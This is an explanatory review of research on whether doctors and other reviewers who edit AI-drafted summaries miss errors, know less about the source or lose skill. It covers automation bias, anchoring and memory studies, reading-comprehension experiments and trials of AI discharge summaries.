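# What human reviewers understand when they edit AI drafts instead of reading the sources

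## The question and the experiments that could answer it

The reviewer of an AI draft checks, corrects and approves a text that an AI system has produced from a source, such as a patient record, a recording, a case file or a text in a foreign language. The reviewer also answers for the result. A colleague who wrote a draft had usually read the source, but an AI draft may be approved without any person having read the source. Researchers in psychology, aviation and medicine have reasons to expect that these reviewers know less, miss errors and lose skill, and some reasons to expect the opposite.

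Suppose a doctor is sending a patient home after nine days in hospital. The record holds several hundred entries, and she took over the ward only two days ago. An AI system has drafted a two-page discharge summary from the record. She reads the summary, opens the record in three places, rewrites two sentences and signs. Some hospitals already work roughly this way. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* describes a ten-week pilot at Stanford in which 11 hospital doctors used AI-drafted summaries of their patients' stays.

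### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

The quality of the final text is how complete and accurate the summary is when the doctor finishes it. The share of errors caught is the proportion of the draft's faults that she corrected. These faults include confabulations, which are statements the record does not support, and omissions, which are important things in the record that the draft leaves out. Her knowledge afterwards is what she knows about the patient with both record and summary closed, such as when the patient's daughter phones that evening with a question. Her later unaided skill is how well she would write a summary from a raw record a year from now, on a day when the system is down.

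Editing an AI draft could give the doctor a better summary but leave her knowing less about the patient, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the record contains 20 facts that the patient's next doctor needs. When she writes the summary herself, she leaves out four and gets one wrong, so 15 are correct. Because she read the whole record, she can still recall 14 of the facts the next day. The AI draft has only three errors. It leaves out a fall on day four, lists a blood thinner that a colleague had stopped, and attributes a spell of confusion to an infection when a sleeping pill caused it. She corrects the blood thinner but misses the other two errors. The final summary has 18 facts right instead of 15, but the next day she can recall only nine.

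If a draft contains *D* faults and the reviewer catches a share *c* of them, the final text contains *D*(1 − *c*) faults, plus any she adds. If that total is smaller than *W*, the number she would have made writing alone, the reviewed draft has fewer faults. With a good enough draft, this is true even when *c* is zero. So as AI systems improve, the final texts can keep getting better while reviewers catch a shrinking share of the faults. Good drafts of this kind already exist. *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports that clinicians who judged 1,294 London summaries were more willing to sign the AI's than the doctors' own. That result is evidence about *D* and *W*, but not about *c* or what the doctor knows.

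### Why understanding might suffer

Anchoring is the tendency to keep a judgement too close to its starting point. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of people to get a number between 0 and 100. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in groups that started from 10 and 45 in groups that started from 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

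A draft is also a starting point, but the analogy is imperfect in two ways. Unlike the number on the wheel, a draft carries a great deal of information, so staying close to it is often correct and does harm only where the draft is wrong. People also anchor on their own starting points. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. Their median estimate was 2,250, compared with 512 among students who saw the same product written in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Similarly, a doctor who writes from the record and starts with the admission note has that note as an anchor.

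The generation effect is that people tend to remember words they produce better than words they read. In *The Generation Effect*, Slamecka and Graf (1978) gave students cards with pairs of words. Some students read a complete pair, such as "rapid" and "fast". Others saw "rapid" and the letter "f", knew the second word was a synonym, and had to produce it. Everyone spoke both words aloud. The students who had produced the words later recognised more of them and were more confident in their answers. In another experiment, which used rhyming pairs and tested recall over five rounds, students recalled 68% of the words they had produced and 61% of the words they had read.

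Slamecka and Graf also tested whether producing a word helps people remember the word next to it. On a recognition test, the benefit was limited to the word the student had generated; a recall test was inconclusive. If the recognition result carries over to prose, a doctor who rewrites two sentences of a draft will remember those two better and the rest of the page no better than any other reader would. But word pairs are very different from a patient record, and the seven-point gap in recall was between words that students had produced and words that the same students had read. The students had seen every word on the test, whereas a doctor who starts from a draft may never have seen the entry about the fall. Missing an entry entirely is a more basic loss than the one Slamecka and Graf measured, and probably a larger one, so a good study has to distinguish the two.

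A reviewer may also come to believe something false. Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978), in *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*, showed 195 students thirty slides of a car hitting a pedestrian. One slide showed a red Datsun at a stop sign for half the students and at a yield sign for the rest. Immediately afterwards, the students answered a questionnaire that mentioned the sign in passing, and for about half of them it mentioned the wrong one. Twenty minutes later, they had to pick which of two slides they had seen. Of those whose questionnaire mentioned the right sign, 75% chose correctly, compared with 41% of those who were misled, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

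Loftus and colleagues ran a separate experiment to check whether misled students remembered the sign they had seen but were going along with the questionnaire. They explained the experiment's purpose and let students state that they had seen one sign and read about the other. Of the 17 who had been misled and had chosen wrongly, only 12% said so. FORRT's *Semantic integration of verbal information into a visual memory*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt, from 2025, to replicate the basic result and counts it a success.

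In an experiment with 648 students, Loftus and colleagues found that the misleading question distorted memories of the slides more when it came just before the memory test than when it came right after the slides. Reading the record first therefore only partly protects a doctor who reads it in the morning and opens the draft in the evening, because her memory of the record is fading when she encounters a false sentence in the draft. Unlike the students, she can open the record again, but something has to make her want to.

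Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when available evidence contradicts it, or to miss what the machine did not flag. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the experiment that first compared people with and without an aid on the same events. Eighty undergraduates flew a simple flight simulator, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right.

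The aid did not flag six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, and students without it missed 0.18. On six other events the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, and students followed the recommendation an average of 3.92 times. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gives the same results as percentages. Students missed 41% of the unflagged events with the aid and 3% without it, and they followed about 65% of the false prompts. In an AI draft, a missing flag corresponds to an omission, and a false prompt corresponds to a confabulation.

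Explaining this as excessive trust does not fit Skitka's figures well. The students relied on the aid even though they underrated it. They thought it gave notice of about 81% of events, when it did so for 94%. Professional pilots behaved similarly in simulated flights that Aviation Today describes. Nearly all of them shut down an engine when a false fire message appeared, then stated on a questionnaire that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire.

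Mosier, Skitka and Heers also studied pilots in simulated flights. When the pilots explained their decisions afterwards, they tended to "remember" cues that would be expected in such a case but had not been there. A reviewer who says she checked a sentence against the record may likewise be sincere but mistaken. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who felt accountable of their own accord did double-check more and make fewer errors, but the researchers found this correlation after the fact, and it gives little reason to think that requiring a signature will by itself make reviewers check the record.

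All of this work predates AI that writes text. Fluent, confident prose could plausibly worsen automation bias more than a cockpit message does. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, raises this concern but notes that the studies it covers did not test it directly.

The case for a loss of skill rests more on an argument than on a single experiment. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about chemical plants and flight decks, where automatic control does the routine work and a person takes over when it fails. Failures are unusual situations, so the person needs more skill than usual, but has had less practice because the automation has been doing the job. Physical skills deteriorate without use. People retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they retrieve it often, and they develop knowledge of how a process behaves by using that knowledge and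 seeing the results. Bainbridge worried that supervisors who had once run their plants by hand were relying on skills that their successors would never acquire. Similarly, a trainee who has only ever corrected summaries may lack the skills of a consultant who has written a thousand of them.

Bainbridge also made a point about short-term knowledge, which more closely matches the doctor's evening phone call. An operator running a plant keeps in mind the results of his own predictions and decisions about it, and these take time to build up. Manual operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who only monitors the plant lacks this knowledge when trouble starts, and enforced activity doesn't supply it. Plants made operators keep logs to hold their attention, but Bainbridge observed that "people can write down numbers without noticing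 what they are." Light editing could easily be the same kind of activity.

### Why a draft might help

However, a doctor who edits an AI draft could plausibly end up knowing more about what matters than one who writes from the record. A nine-day hospital record is long, repetitive and badly ordered, and a doctor who writes from it spends much of her time hunting for dates and retyping drug names. A clear draft gives her the outline in two minutes, and she could spend the time she saves on the entries that look odd.

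Several of the experiments that show harm also show that accurate help improves results. Skitka's students got 88.67 events out of 100 right with the aid and 83.68 without it, because the aid was usually correct. In Loftus's large experiment, students who had read an accurate mention of the sign remembered it better than students who had read no mention of it. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, correct computer alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect ones raised them by 86.6%.

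These results support the idea that an aid can point people to the right thing, but give less support to the idea that it frees attention for other work. Skitka's students did no better at the joystick task with the aid than without it, and found the session just as hard. For AI drafts, then, much depends on how the doctor uses the time she saves. The hospital presumably bought the system so that she could see more patients, and if she uses the time that way, the optimists are probably wrong about her. They may well be right if she reads the difficult parts of the record instead.

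### An experiment that would settle it

The ideal study would recruit doctors who write discharge summaries as part of their job, give them all the same simulated records, and randomly assign each doctor to one of three ways of working. The first group would write the summary from the record. The second group would do source-first review, in which they read the record, note their main findings, and only then open the draft. The third group would do draft-first review, in which they start with the draft and can consult the record, one click away, as much or as little as they like. Each doctor should work in only one way. Hirshman and Bjork (1988) found evidence that experiments inflate the generation effect when the same people both read and generate items, partly because people divide their attention unevenly between the two kinds of item.

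Both reviewing groups get identical drafts, in which the researchers have planted confabulations and omissions. Both kinds are needed because how well reviewers catch one may predict little about how well they catch the other. *For the record*, a 2026 review of AI-drafted clinical notes, points out that omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the reviewer has to notice what is missing. The faults should also be rare, because doctors who find three errors in the first draft will check the next one unusually closely. Bainbridge similarly warned against artificially raising a machine's failure rate, because operators stop trusting it. With rare faults, the study would need many drafts or many doctors, which would make it expensive.

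Raters score the finished summaries against the record without knowing which group wrote each one. The researchers then take away both the record and the summary and ask the doctors about the patient. The questions have to cover facts that the draft handled in different ways, because the mechanisms lead to different expectations for each kind of fact.

| Fact in the record | Treatment in the draft | Expected memory of a draft-first reviewer, compared with a writer |
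|---|---|---|
| A penicillin reaction on day two | Correct | A little worse, if producing text aids memory; better, if the writer overlooked the reaction |
| A fall on day four | Missing | Much worse, unless the reviewer opened that part of the record |
| Confusion that a sleeping pill caused | Blamed on an infection | Often wrong, and wrong in the draft's direction |

A test that covered only the first kind of fact could accurately find no harm, but the result would apply only to those facts.

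A second closed-book test should follow after a delay, since a difference that doesn't show after ten minutes may show after a week, and one that shows at first can disappear. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) had participants come up with ideas and write them out, with and without AI, and asked them a week later which had been their own. Measuring skill requires an even longer study, in which the groups keep to their ways of working for months and then each write up a new record without AI.

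The designers would also have to decide whether to fix the time doctors spend. Giving every group forty minutes would compare how well doctors learn about a patient with each method. Letting doctors stop when they like would show what happens on a ward, where the main effect of a draft may be that people spend less time with the record. Both versions are worth running. It would also be worth adding a group that reads the whole record and writes nothing, to separate what is lost by not writing from what is lost by not reading.

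### The usual shortcuts

Most research falls short of this design somewhere, and the particular gap decides what a result can support.

A common substitute is to compare editing an AI draft with editing a human one. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), researchers edited scientific abstracts written by either an AI or a person. When they did not know which was which, they saw the AI abstracts as closer to ready for submission and felt more confident about their edits to them. Because everyone was editing someone else's text, the study can compare the two kinds of draft but cannot show how editing differs from writing.

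Other studies measure only the text. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated summaries of simulated primary care records, and the AI's summary got the higher average rating in 25 of 70 cases. These ratings don't measure what the person who signs a summary would remember. Edit distance, the number of character changes that turn the draft into the final version, doesn't measure this either, and a reviewer can make many changes while missing errors elsewhere. In *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), doctors edited 48 of 58 drafts but caught only 6 of 22 wrongly expanded abbreviations.

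Many experiments, including those by Slamecka and Graf, Loftus, and Skitka, use students. Students have little background knowledge to check a draft against, whereas a specialist may notice an impossible dose without opening the record, so student samples may exaggerate how many errors get through. The example of the pilots and their engine is a reason to be cautious about assuming that experts would catch many more. Expertise also complicates the memory test, because an experienced doctor can guess much of a typical case, so the questions have to be about things she could learn only from this record.

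Finally, many studies have people read a summary and then answer questions, without editing the text or being responsible for it. Editors have to judge each sentence and replace some of them, which should help them understand more than reading alone would, so these studies probably overstate how much understanding editors lose by not reading the sources. The size of the overstatement depends on how heavily people edit in practice, since a doctor who changes two sentences in two pages does little more than read.

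## Readers tested after a summary or the original text

Several experiments directly test what people know after they read an AI-written text, which few studies of AI drafts do. The participants read the text but did not edit it. Readers of AI text understood less in some experiments and more in others, and much of this difference comes from what the researchers compared. Some compared a summary with the original text, while others compared an AI's account with a person's. Only a comparison with the original applies directly to a doctor who reads a draft instead of the record.

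### A summary in place of the passage

Etkin, Etkin and colleagues (2025), in *Differential effects of GPT-based tools on comprehension of standardized passages*, ran the experiment closest to her situation. Their 195 participants, aged 18 to 22, were recruited through an online site. Each was given five reading passages from the ACT, an American college admissions test, in random order. They read one passage without AI, one only as a GPT-4 summary, and one as an outline that expanded into the full text. They read the other two in full with a chatbot alongside. One chatbot answered any questions the reader chose to ask, and the other led the reader through a Socratic discussion. After each passage, the text disappeared and participants answered its ten multiple-choice questions from the ACT.

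The researchers divided people by their score on the passage they read without AI. The 124 who scored at or above the median answered 82.5% of the questions correctly on that passage and 66.5% after reading a summary. The difference is 0.83 standard deviations (Cohen's d), where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 large. The 71 people below the median scored 44.9% without AI and 55.4% after a summary (d = 0.45). At face value, summaries reduce comprehension for good readers and improve it for weak ones.

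Part of that pattern is probably regression to the mean. A score on ten questions about one passage depends partly on luck, such as a familiar topic or a good guess. People in the high group had, on average, been lucky on that passage and could expect to do worse on the next one whatever they read, while people in the low group could expect to do better. Scores with the chatbot that readers were free to ignore give a rough idea of the effect's size. The average across all 195 people was about 68% with that chatbot and 69% without AI, yet the high group scored seven points lower with it and the low group 11 points higher.

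Etkin and colleagues also split participants by their scores on the ACT or SAT, admissions tests that most had taken one to five years earlier. Luck on the day of the experiment could not affect this split. The table shows the percentage of correct answers under both splits.

| Group | Passage, no AI | Summary only | Passage with optional chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score on the no-AI passage (124 people) | 82.5 | 66.5 | 75.1 |
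| Low score on the no-AI passage (71) | 44.9 | 55.4 | 56.2 |
| High admissions score (71) | 76.5 | 67.6 | 74.4 |
| Low admissions score (71) | 66.2 | 61.5 | 66.9 |
| No admissions test (53) | 62.1 | 56.8 | 61.7 |

With the independent split, good readers still scored about nine points lower when they had only the summary. The drop was statistically significant, but its effect size (d = 0.35) was less than half that of the headline effect. The other two groups lost about five points each, which could be chance in groups this small, so the benefit to weak readers disappeared. Across all readers, the average score fell from about 69% to 62%.

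The researchers found no apparent hallucinations when they reviewed the AI's output. The likely cause, which they also suspected, is that the summaries left out much of the passage's detail and nuance. The participants couldn't recover it because they never saw the original, whereas a doctor can open the record.

### Looking things up and taking notes

Readers may also learn less from a ready-made text because someone else has assembled it. Melumad and Yun (2025), in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, tested this idea in seven experiments with 10,462 participants, who learned about a topic from an AI's synthesis or through ordinary web search. They theorized that people build knowledge by finding sources and piecing them together, so a synthesis should leave them with shallower knowledge even when it contains the same core facts. The results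 supported this, and those who read a synthesis also rated their own knowledge as shallower.

infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) describes an experiment that tested what people could do with their knowledge. In it, 1,501 evaluators rated advice without knowing how its writers had looked up the topic. They found the advice written after AI use less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to adopt it. Writing such advice resembles taking the evening phone call from the patient's daughter, when the doctor has to explain something in her own words. The ratings are still an indirect measure of knowledge, because poor advice can also come from low effort. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* points out that the participants' pay did not depend on the quality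 of their advice. A doctor who signs a summary has more at stake.

Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues, in *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory*, gave everyone the original text and varied how they studied it. The researchers recruited 405 pupils aged 14 and 15 from seven English schools and analysed results from 344. Each pupil spent 10 to 15 minutes on each of two history passages of about 385 words, one on apartheid and one on the Cuban Missile Crisis. Every pupil studied one passage with only a chatbot to help. For the other passage, 184 pupils took notes without AI, and 160 took notes and also had the chatbot. Three days later, the pupils sat an unannounced test. They wrote down everything they remembered, then answered short questions that required connecting ideas from different parts of the text, and finally questions about its details.

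Pupils understood and remembered significantly more when they had taken notes, with or without the chatbot, than when they had used the chatbot alone. Yet most preferred the chatbot to note-taking and thought it had helped them more. The study had no group that only read the passage, so it cannot show whether the chatbot did any harm. Using the chatbot may have been no worse than only reading, and the notes may explain the whole difference. That would fit the generation effect, and it gives some support to the note-making step in source-first review.

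Writing the notes oneself may matter less than this suggests. In *Designing and Evaluating AI Margin Notes in Document Reader Software*, Joshi and Vogel (2026) had people read documents of about 500 words while making notes in the margin. One experiment compared six ways of producing the notes, ranging from AI-written summaries to practice questions that the reader answered. Two hours later, a six-question test on each document showed no measurable effect of how much of the work the AI had done. The documents were easy enough for 13-year-olds, so the test may have missed a modest difference. But the participants had the whole document on screen throughout. If having the source in view matters most, AI help could be fairly harmless for a reviewer who reads the record alongside it.

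### When readers of the AI text knew more

Experiments published in *Social Science Computer Review* found an advantage for AI-written summaries of historical events. In one experiment with 193 participants, people who read an AI-written summary of the Seattle General Strike of 1919 recalled more facts than people who read a human-written post about it.

This is good evidence that an AI system can explain an event clearly, but the experiment compared the AI's text with a human-written secondary account, not with the newspapers, letters and union records a historian would use. The closest counterpart in a hospital is a doctor who would otherwise rely on a colleague's handover note, as doctors taking over a ward often do. She might well know more after reading the AI's version, but the result does not support using it to replace her own reading of the patient's record.

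*RELAY* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) also found an advantage for AI text, this time over summaries by experts. Fifty US residents with no medical training each worked through six abstracts of Cochrane reviews, which pool the research on a medical question. For three abstracts, they read the plain-language summary written by an author or editor of the review. For the other three, they asked a chatbot at least three questions about the abstract, then read a new summary the AI had tailored to those questions.

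Comprehension scores averaged 9.83 with the AI's summaries and 9.03 with the experts'. The difference was 0.80 points (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 1.39), or about 0.38 standard deviations. Twenty-seven people did better with the AI's summaries and 13 with the experts'.

Two things besides the quality of the AI's writing could explain this. Everyone read the expert summaries first, so practice may have raised the later scores. The AI condition also included a conversation, and asking questions about an abstract is a more active way to learn than reading a finished page. Chan and colleagues acknowledge both points. They also cite an earlier crowdsourced evaluation by Guo and colleagues, in which readers rated AI-written and human-written summaries similarly but understood the human ones better. Together, the two results suggest the advantage may come from the questions and the tailoring.

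Tailoring a summary to its reader may make it easier to understand but less faithful to its source, which a comprehension score doesn't measure. In a separate evaluation, Chan and colleagues measured how well the abstract supported the claims in each summary. GPT-5.2 scored 0.976 without personalisation and 0.923 when its prompt included a first-person account of the reader's background. A reader who has seen only the summary will have trouble noticing claims that the source doesn't support.

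Research on AI in education is also more favourable than the experiments with summaries alone. *The calculator analogy* cites four large meta-analyses from 2025 that associate AI use with moderate to large gains in achievement and knowledge. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* reports that AI learning aids raised knowledge scores by 0.53 standard deviations among students of the health professions, who are closer to expert reviewers. That estimate combines 12 trials with 955 students, and its certainty was rated very low. The trials also varied so much that a new one could plausibly find harm. A learning aid that adapts to a student also differs from a summary that replaces the source.

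Studies of AI-simplified texts address the question more directly, but their results conflict. A survey by Al-Refai, Colunga Reyes and colleagues (2025), *Human–AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad*, cites a study in which ChatGPT's simplifications improved students' comprehension. Shanahan on Literacy's *AI and Reading Comprehension* reports only a handful of studies, with mixed results and inadequate analysis.

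### What decides the direction

A simple model accounts for much of the disagreement. Suppose a summary includes a share *k* of the facts on a test, and its readers remember a share *s* of those facts. Readers of the original remember a share *r* of all the tested facts. Ignoring guesses, the summary's readers score higher if *ks* is greater than *r*. For example, if *s* is 75% and *r* is 50%, the summary's readers score higher when it includes more than two-thirds of the tested facts.

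The choice of questions largely determines *k*. Etkin and colleagues used questions written for the full passage, some of which probably concerned details that the summary dropped. Chan and colleagues used questions that people could answer from a plain-language summary alone, and their medical annotators chose questions about a study's purpose and results, not its methods. With questions like these, *k* is close to one, and a shorter, clearer text has an advantage.

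Neither kind of test is wrong, but *k* is zero for an omission such as the patient's fall on day four. A doctor who reads only the draft could score higher than a colleague on the main points and still be unable to correct the omission.

Skilled readers should have more to lose, because they get more from the original and so have a higher *r*. The results of Etkin's experiment fit this prediction, with scores dropping nine points for people with high admissions scores and about five for the others, but the samples were too small to show whether the losses differ. Among Chan's 50 participants, neither education nor health literacy predicted who gained from the AI's summaries, but this is also weak evidence because nobody in the study read an original instead of a summary.

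These studies barely test whether a draft frees time for the difficult parts of the source. Etkin's participants could not go back to the passage after a summary, and Kreijkes's pupils had the same time limits in every condition. The nearest evidence comes from a university course about AI that researchers followed for eight weeks. In Tech & Learning's *The Right AI Can Help Students With Assigned Readings, Suggests New Research*, one of the researchers, Fu, describes students who read AI summaries as their main text and read only selected parts of the original. The course had taught good ways of prompting the AI, but only 4.3% of the students' prompts used them. Reading selectively could still be efficient if students chose the right passages, but a summary is a poor guide to which passages to read because it doesn't show where it has left something out.

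### Summaries shift judgement as well

A slanted summary can sway readers even when they know all the relevant facts. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested this with 2,004 US adults in a preregistered experiment, with hypotheses fixed in advance. Participants looked at a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had 12 results in random order, with four stressing benefits, four stressing harms and four neutral. Most participants also saw a 100-word AI summary of the results at the top or middle of the page. The researchers had told the AI to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms.

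The summaries contained only information that was also in the results below them, yet they changed people's attitudes. On a six-point scale, a summary of benefits raised approval by 0.375 points compared with a page without a summary (d = 0.25), and a summary of harms lowered it by 0.398 (d = 0.27). Summaries of harms also changed people's intentions and policy support, by slightly less. The effects of summaries of benefits on these two measures were not statistically significant. Placing the summary at the top strengthened its effect on attitudes, as anchoring would predict, but not its effect on intentions or policy support. People spent about as long on the page with a summary as without one.

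Having balanced material on the same page did not cancel the effect of the summary's slant, which is worrying for reviewers. But participants could not click on the results, had no task that required them to compare the results with the summary, and typically finished the whole study in under five minutes. A doctor who checks a draft against the record, by contrast, has a reason to look for disagreement. The slant was also deliberate, so the study does not show how often ordinary summaries are slanted.

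In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) had five families of AI models summarise texts. The summary's sentiment differed from the original's in 26.42% of cases. People were also more willing to buy a product after reading an AI summary of a review than after reading the review itself. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, the 70 participants said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and 52% after reading an original. The "32% more likely" in the paper's abstract is therefore a difference of 32 percentage points.

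The purchase experiment shows that readers follow a summary that reverses its source, but the researchers picked summaries with extreme changes, such as from negative to positive. The figures together therefore don't show that a quarter of AI summaries have so large an effect on buyers. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), breaks the changes down for four models. Only 1.4% to 2.2% of their summaries of Amazon reviews turned a negative review into a positive one. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which would presumably make people less keen to buy.

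The 26% figure also depends on a crude measure. An AI model labelled each text as positive, negative or neutral, and any difference between the labels counted as a change. A peer reviewer objected that many texts mix praise and criticism, so a single label may oversimplify them. In reply to another reviewer, Alessa and colleagues added two newer models, which changed the label for 26.5% and 27.8% of product reviews and for more than 40% of news interviews. All of the models are small or old by late 2026 standards, so the rate for the systems hospitals use now could be quite different.

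### From ordinary readers to expert reviewers

The percentages in these experiments do not apply to a doctor with a patient record. The participants were pupils, young adults and members of the public, who mostly read short texts that had little to do with their work. None of them had to correct a draft or take responsibility for it. Newer systems may also keep more of what matters than the 2024 version of GPT-4 that Etkin and colleagues used. But a two-page summary of several hundred entries still has to leave most of them out, and the doctor can learn about the omitted entries only from the record, a colleague or the patient.

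Readers' impressions of AI text were also a poor guide to what they had learned. The pupils in Kreijkes's study preferred the method that left them remembering less. In Chan's study, ratings of a summary's quality had almost no correlation with how well people understood it. Experts may judge their own understanding better, but a hospital should not treat doctors' reports of feeling well informed by AI drafts as a measure of what they understand.

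Expertise might protect reviewers from a slanted summary, though the evidence is mixed. In Xu's experiment, people who considered themselves familiar with an issue were less swayed by a summary of its benefits, but no less swayed by a summary of its harms. Rating oneself as familiar with raw milk is also much weaker evidence of expertise than having practised medicine for 20 years.

Prior knowledge probably helps readers most when an omission breaks a familiar pattern. A cardiologist who reads that a patient has an irregular heartbeat will expect a blood thinner on the drug list, and will open the record if there isn't one. But if the summary leaves out that the patient fell on day four, her training gives her no similar reason to suspect it.

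## Doctors editing AI-written hospital summaries

Researchers have studied doctors editing AI drafts in experiments and on working wards, measuring the finished text, the time it took and how much of the draft the doctors changed. These measures give some indirect evidence about whether reviewers catch errors. In the studies described here, no one took away the record and the summary and then questioned the doctors about the patient, and the evidence about what doctors remember comes almost entirely from interviews.

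### Ten minutes with the record, three with the draft

Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, used 100 real admissions of four to eight days to general medical wards at New York University's hospitals. For each admission, the researchers had two versions of the hospital course, the part of a discharge summary that narrates the stay. The patient's own doctors had written one, and an AI tool inside the hospital's record system, running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, had written the other.

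Ten residents, who are doctors in specialist training, edited these texts. They read each patient's record, without the discharge narrative, for 10 minutes. They then had 3 minutes to make a version more complete, concise and cohesive and to remove any confabulations. The versions came in random order, and the residents weren't told who had written each one. No resident wrote a summary from scratch, so the experiment compares two kinds of draft but doesn't compare editing with writing.

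The main measure was edit distance, specifically Levenshtein distance, which is the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the draft into the edited version. Suppose a draft reads "Warfarin started on day four", and the doctor corrects "started" to "stopped". Three of the 28 characters change, so the distance is 3, or about 11% of the phrase. If she misses the error and only changes "four" to "4", she substitutes one character and deletes three. The distance is then 4, or about 14%, even though the patient's next doctor will still think he is taking warfarin.

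By this measure, the residents changed an average of 31.5% of each AI draft and 44.8% of each doctor's draft. Part of the gap is due to length. The AI drafts averaged 282 words and the doctors' drafts 226, so the same number of changes would be a smaller percentage of an AI draft. The raw counts were 617 characters for AI drafts and 782 for doctors' drafts, and the difference was not statistically significant. The residents removed similar amounts from both but added 359 characters to the doctors' drafts and only 197 to the AI drafts, which suggests that they found more missing from the doctors' drafts.

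Small and colleagues took the lighter editing as a sign that the AI drafts were better, but residents would also have edited lightly if they had accepted too much from a fluent draft. The quality ratings are more informative. Eight senior hospital doctors, who also did not know which texts had started as AI drafts, compared the edited texts in pairs. On a scale from −10 to 10, where positive scores favour the AI, the edited AI versions averaged 3.0 for completeness and −0.98 for freedom from confabulation. The overall scores did not differ significantly.

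The confabulation result comes from 200 comparisons. The raters saw no difference in 129, thought the doctor's version had fewer confabulations in 52, and thought the AI's had fewer in 19. They judged most of the 52 differences to be slight and attributed many of the AI's confabulations to awkward wording or events in the wrong order. The review *For the record* reports the same trade-off in notes of clinic visits, where AI systems left out less than clinicians did but made up more.

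Small and colleagues call their result the first evidence that AI drafts may lead hurried doctors to make more documentation errors than they do now. The experiment supports a weaker claim, because nobody counted the confabulations before the residents started editing. The AI drafts may have had more of them to begin with (a higher *D*), in which case the residents could have caught the same share (*c*) in both kinds of draft and still left more in the AI drafts. The tool also could not take in a whole record at once, so it worked from summaries of summaries, which the researchers blame for frequent mistakes in chronology. Newer models do not need this workaround, so *D* has probably fallen since, but the experiment gives no estimate of *c* for either kind of draft.

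The experiment does show that reading the sources first doesn't guarantee that reviewers will catch every error. The residents had all read the record before they saw a draft, and they still missed some confabulations. In a commentary on the experiment, *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries*, Subramanian and Rosner (2025) suggest that the 10-minute limit and the unfamiliar patients made subtle errors harder to detect. That seems right. A doctor who had looked after the patient all week would presumably do better than the residents, and one who took over the ward two days ago would fall somewhere in between.

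### Anchoring, or a better draft?

A second experiment did include writing from scratch. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), six emergency physicians in Seoul wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases in a simulated record system. After an hour's break, they went through the same cases in a new order, this time editing an AI draft. The median time per note fell from 69.5 to 32 seconds. Three other emergency physicians then rated the manual note, the unedited draft and the edited draft side by side, without knowing which was which. The table gives their average scores on a scale from 1 to 5.

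| Quality | Manual note | Untouched AI draft | Edited AI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Clinical usefulness | 3.85 | 4.16 | 4.17 |

The edited notes scored higher than the manual notes on all four qualities. But they scored slightly lower than the unedited drafts on completeness and correctness, so the physicians' edits apparently made the drafts shorter and a little worse. The edited notes also shared more wording with the draft than with the note the same physician had written earlier, averaging 0.83 against the draft and 0.69 against the physician's own note on a scale from 0 to 1.

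The obvious explanation is anchoring. The physicians had formed their own view of each case, and most then let the draft replace it. Only one of the six produced edited notes about as close to the earlier manual notes as to the drafts.

However, anyone who edits a text instead of replacing it will end up with something similar. A physician who is satisfied with a sentence has no reason to replace it with the wording she used an hour ago. The raters also rated the drafts above the manual notes on everything except conciseness, so staying close to them was mostly a good decision. Anchoring did harm only if the physicians kept something false that they would not have written themselves, or left out something true that they would have included.

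Song and colleagues collected some evidence on both. They found one confabulation in the 50 drafts, which described a splint and a dressing that the patient never received. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. That counts against strong anchoring, although it is a single error and a rather conspicuous one.

They also found six drafts that omitted something. Of the 36 manual notes for those cases, 21 left out the same item, which the researchers took as a sign that the items did not matter much. The other 15 notes included the item, and the physician who wrote each one later received a draft without it. Checking whether the physicians put it back would be about as direct a test of anchoring as this experiment allows. The published audit doesn't report this, because it compares the omissions only with the manual notes.

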